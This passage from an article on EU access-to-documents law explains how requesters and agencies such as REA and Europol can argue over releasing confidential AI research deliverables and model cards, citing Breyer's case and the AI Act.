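The conflict between confidentiality and access remains under the rules for newer projects. Horizon Europe's standard grant agreement requires the parties to keep confidential any information they have identified in writing as sensitive, unless the law requires disclosure. This closely resembles the Horizon 2020 clause in Breyer's case. REA should therefore have to treat a "sensitive" label the same way as a "confidential" one.

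The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the public little information at the research stage. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The act classes lie detectors for border authorities as high-risk, and a company that wants to test one in real-world conditions has to register the test in an EU database. But tests for border control go into a section that the public cannot read.

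Once a technology is ready for use, an authority may have stronger grounds for secrecy than a research agency had, which weakens the case for delaying public debate until then. Europol, the EU police agency, received a request for the "model cards" of its AI tools, which describe the tools' intended use and evaluations. It refused to release three of the four documents and released only part of the other. The European Ombudsman noted in May 2026 that Europol had relied on public security. Regulation 1049/2001 has no overriding public interest test for that exception, so a requester who waits for deployment may be unable to make Breyer's argument at all.

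### What a requester can argue and what an agency can refuse

A requester can now insist that the agency examine every document and release whatever does not reveal the participants' own know-how. Under the 2021 ruling, the exception does not cover general legal and ethical analysis, descriptions of existing products or plans to lobby public authorities. The requester can also ask the agency to explain what harm disclosing each passage would cause. If the agency answers that the participants were obliged to respect fundamental rights anyway, the requester can cite the 2023 judgment.

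To obtain the protected passages, the requester still needs evidence that the project's publications omit something, such as information about errors across different groups of travellers. Requesting only the deliverable that should contain the missing information also keeps the request well below REA's limit of ten documents.

The agency can still refuse to release technical designs, working methods, progress reports and a consortium's analysis of its own system if release would help competitors and the requester offers only general reasons. It can extend its deadline to consult the companies, and it can try to narrow a request it considers too large. It could also ask the courts to accept a general presumption that disclosing confidential research deliverables causes harm, a possibility the General Court left open in 2021. If the courts accepted it, the agency would no longer have to examine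 each deliverable before refusing.
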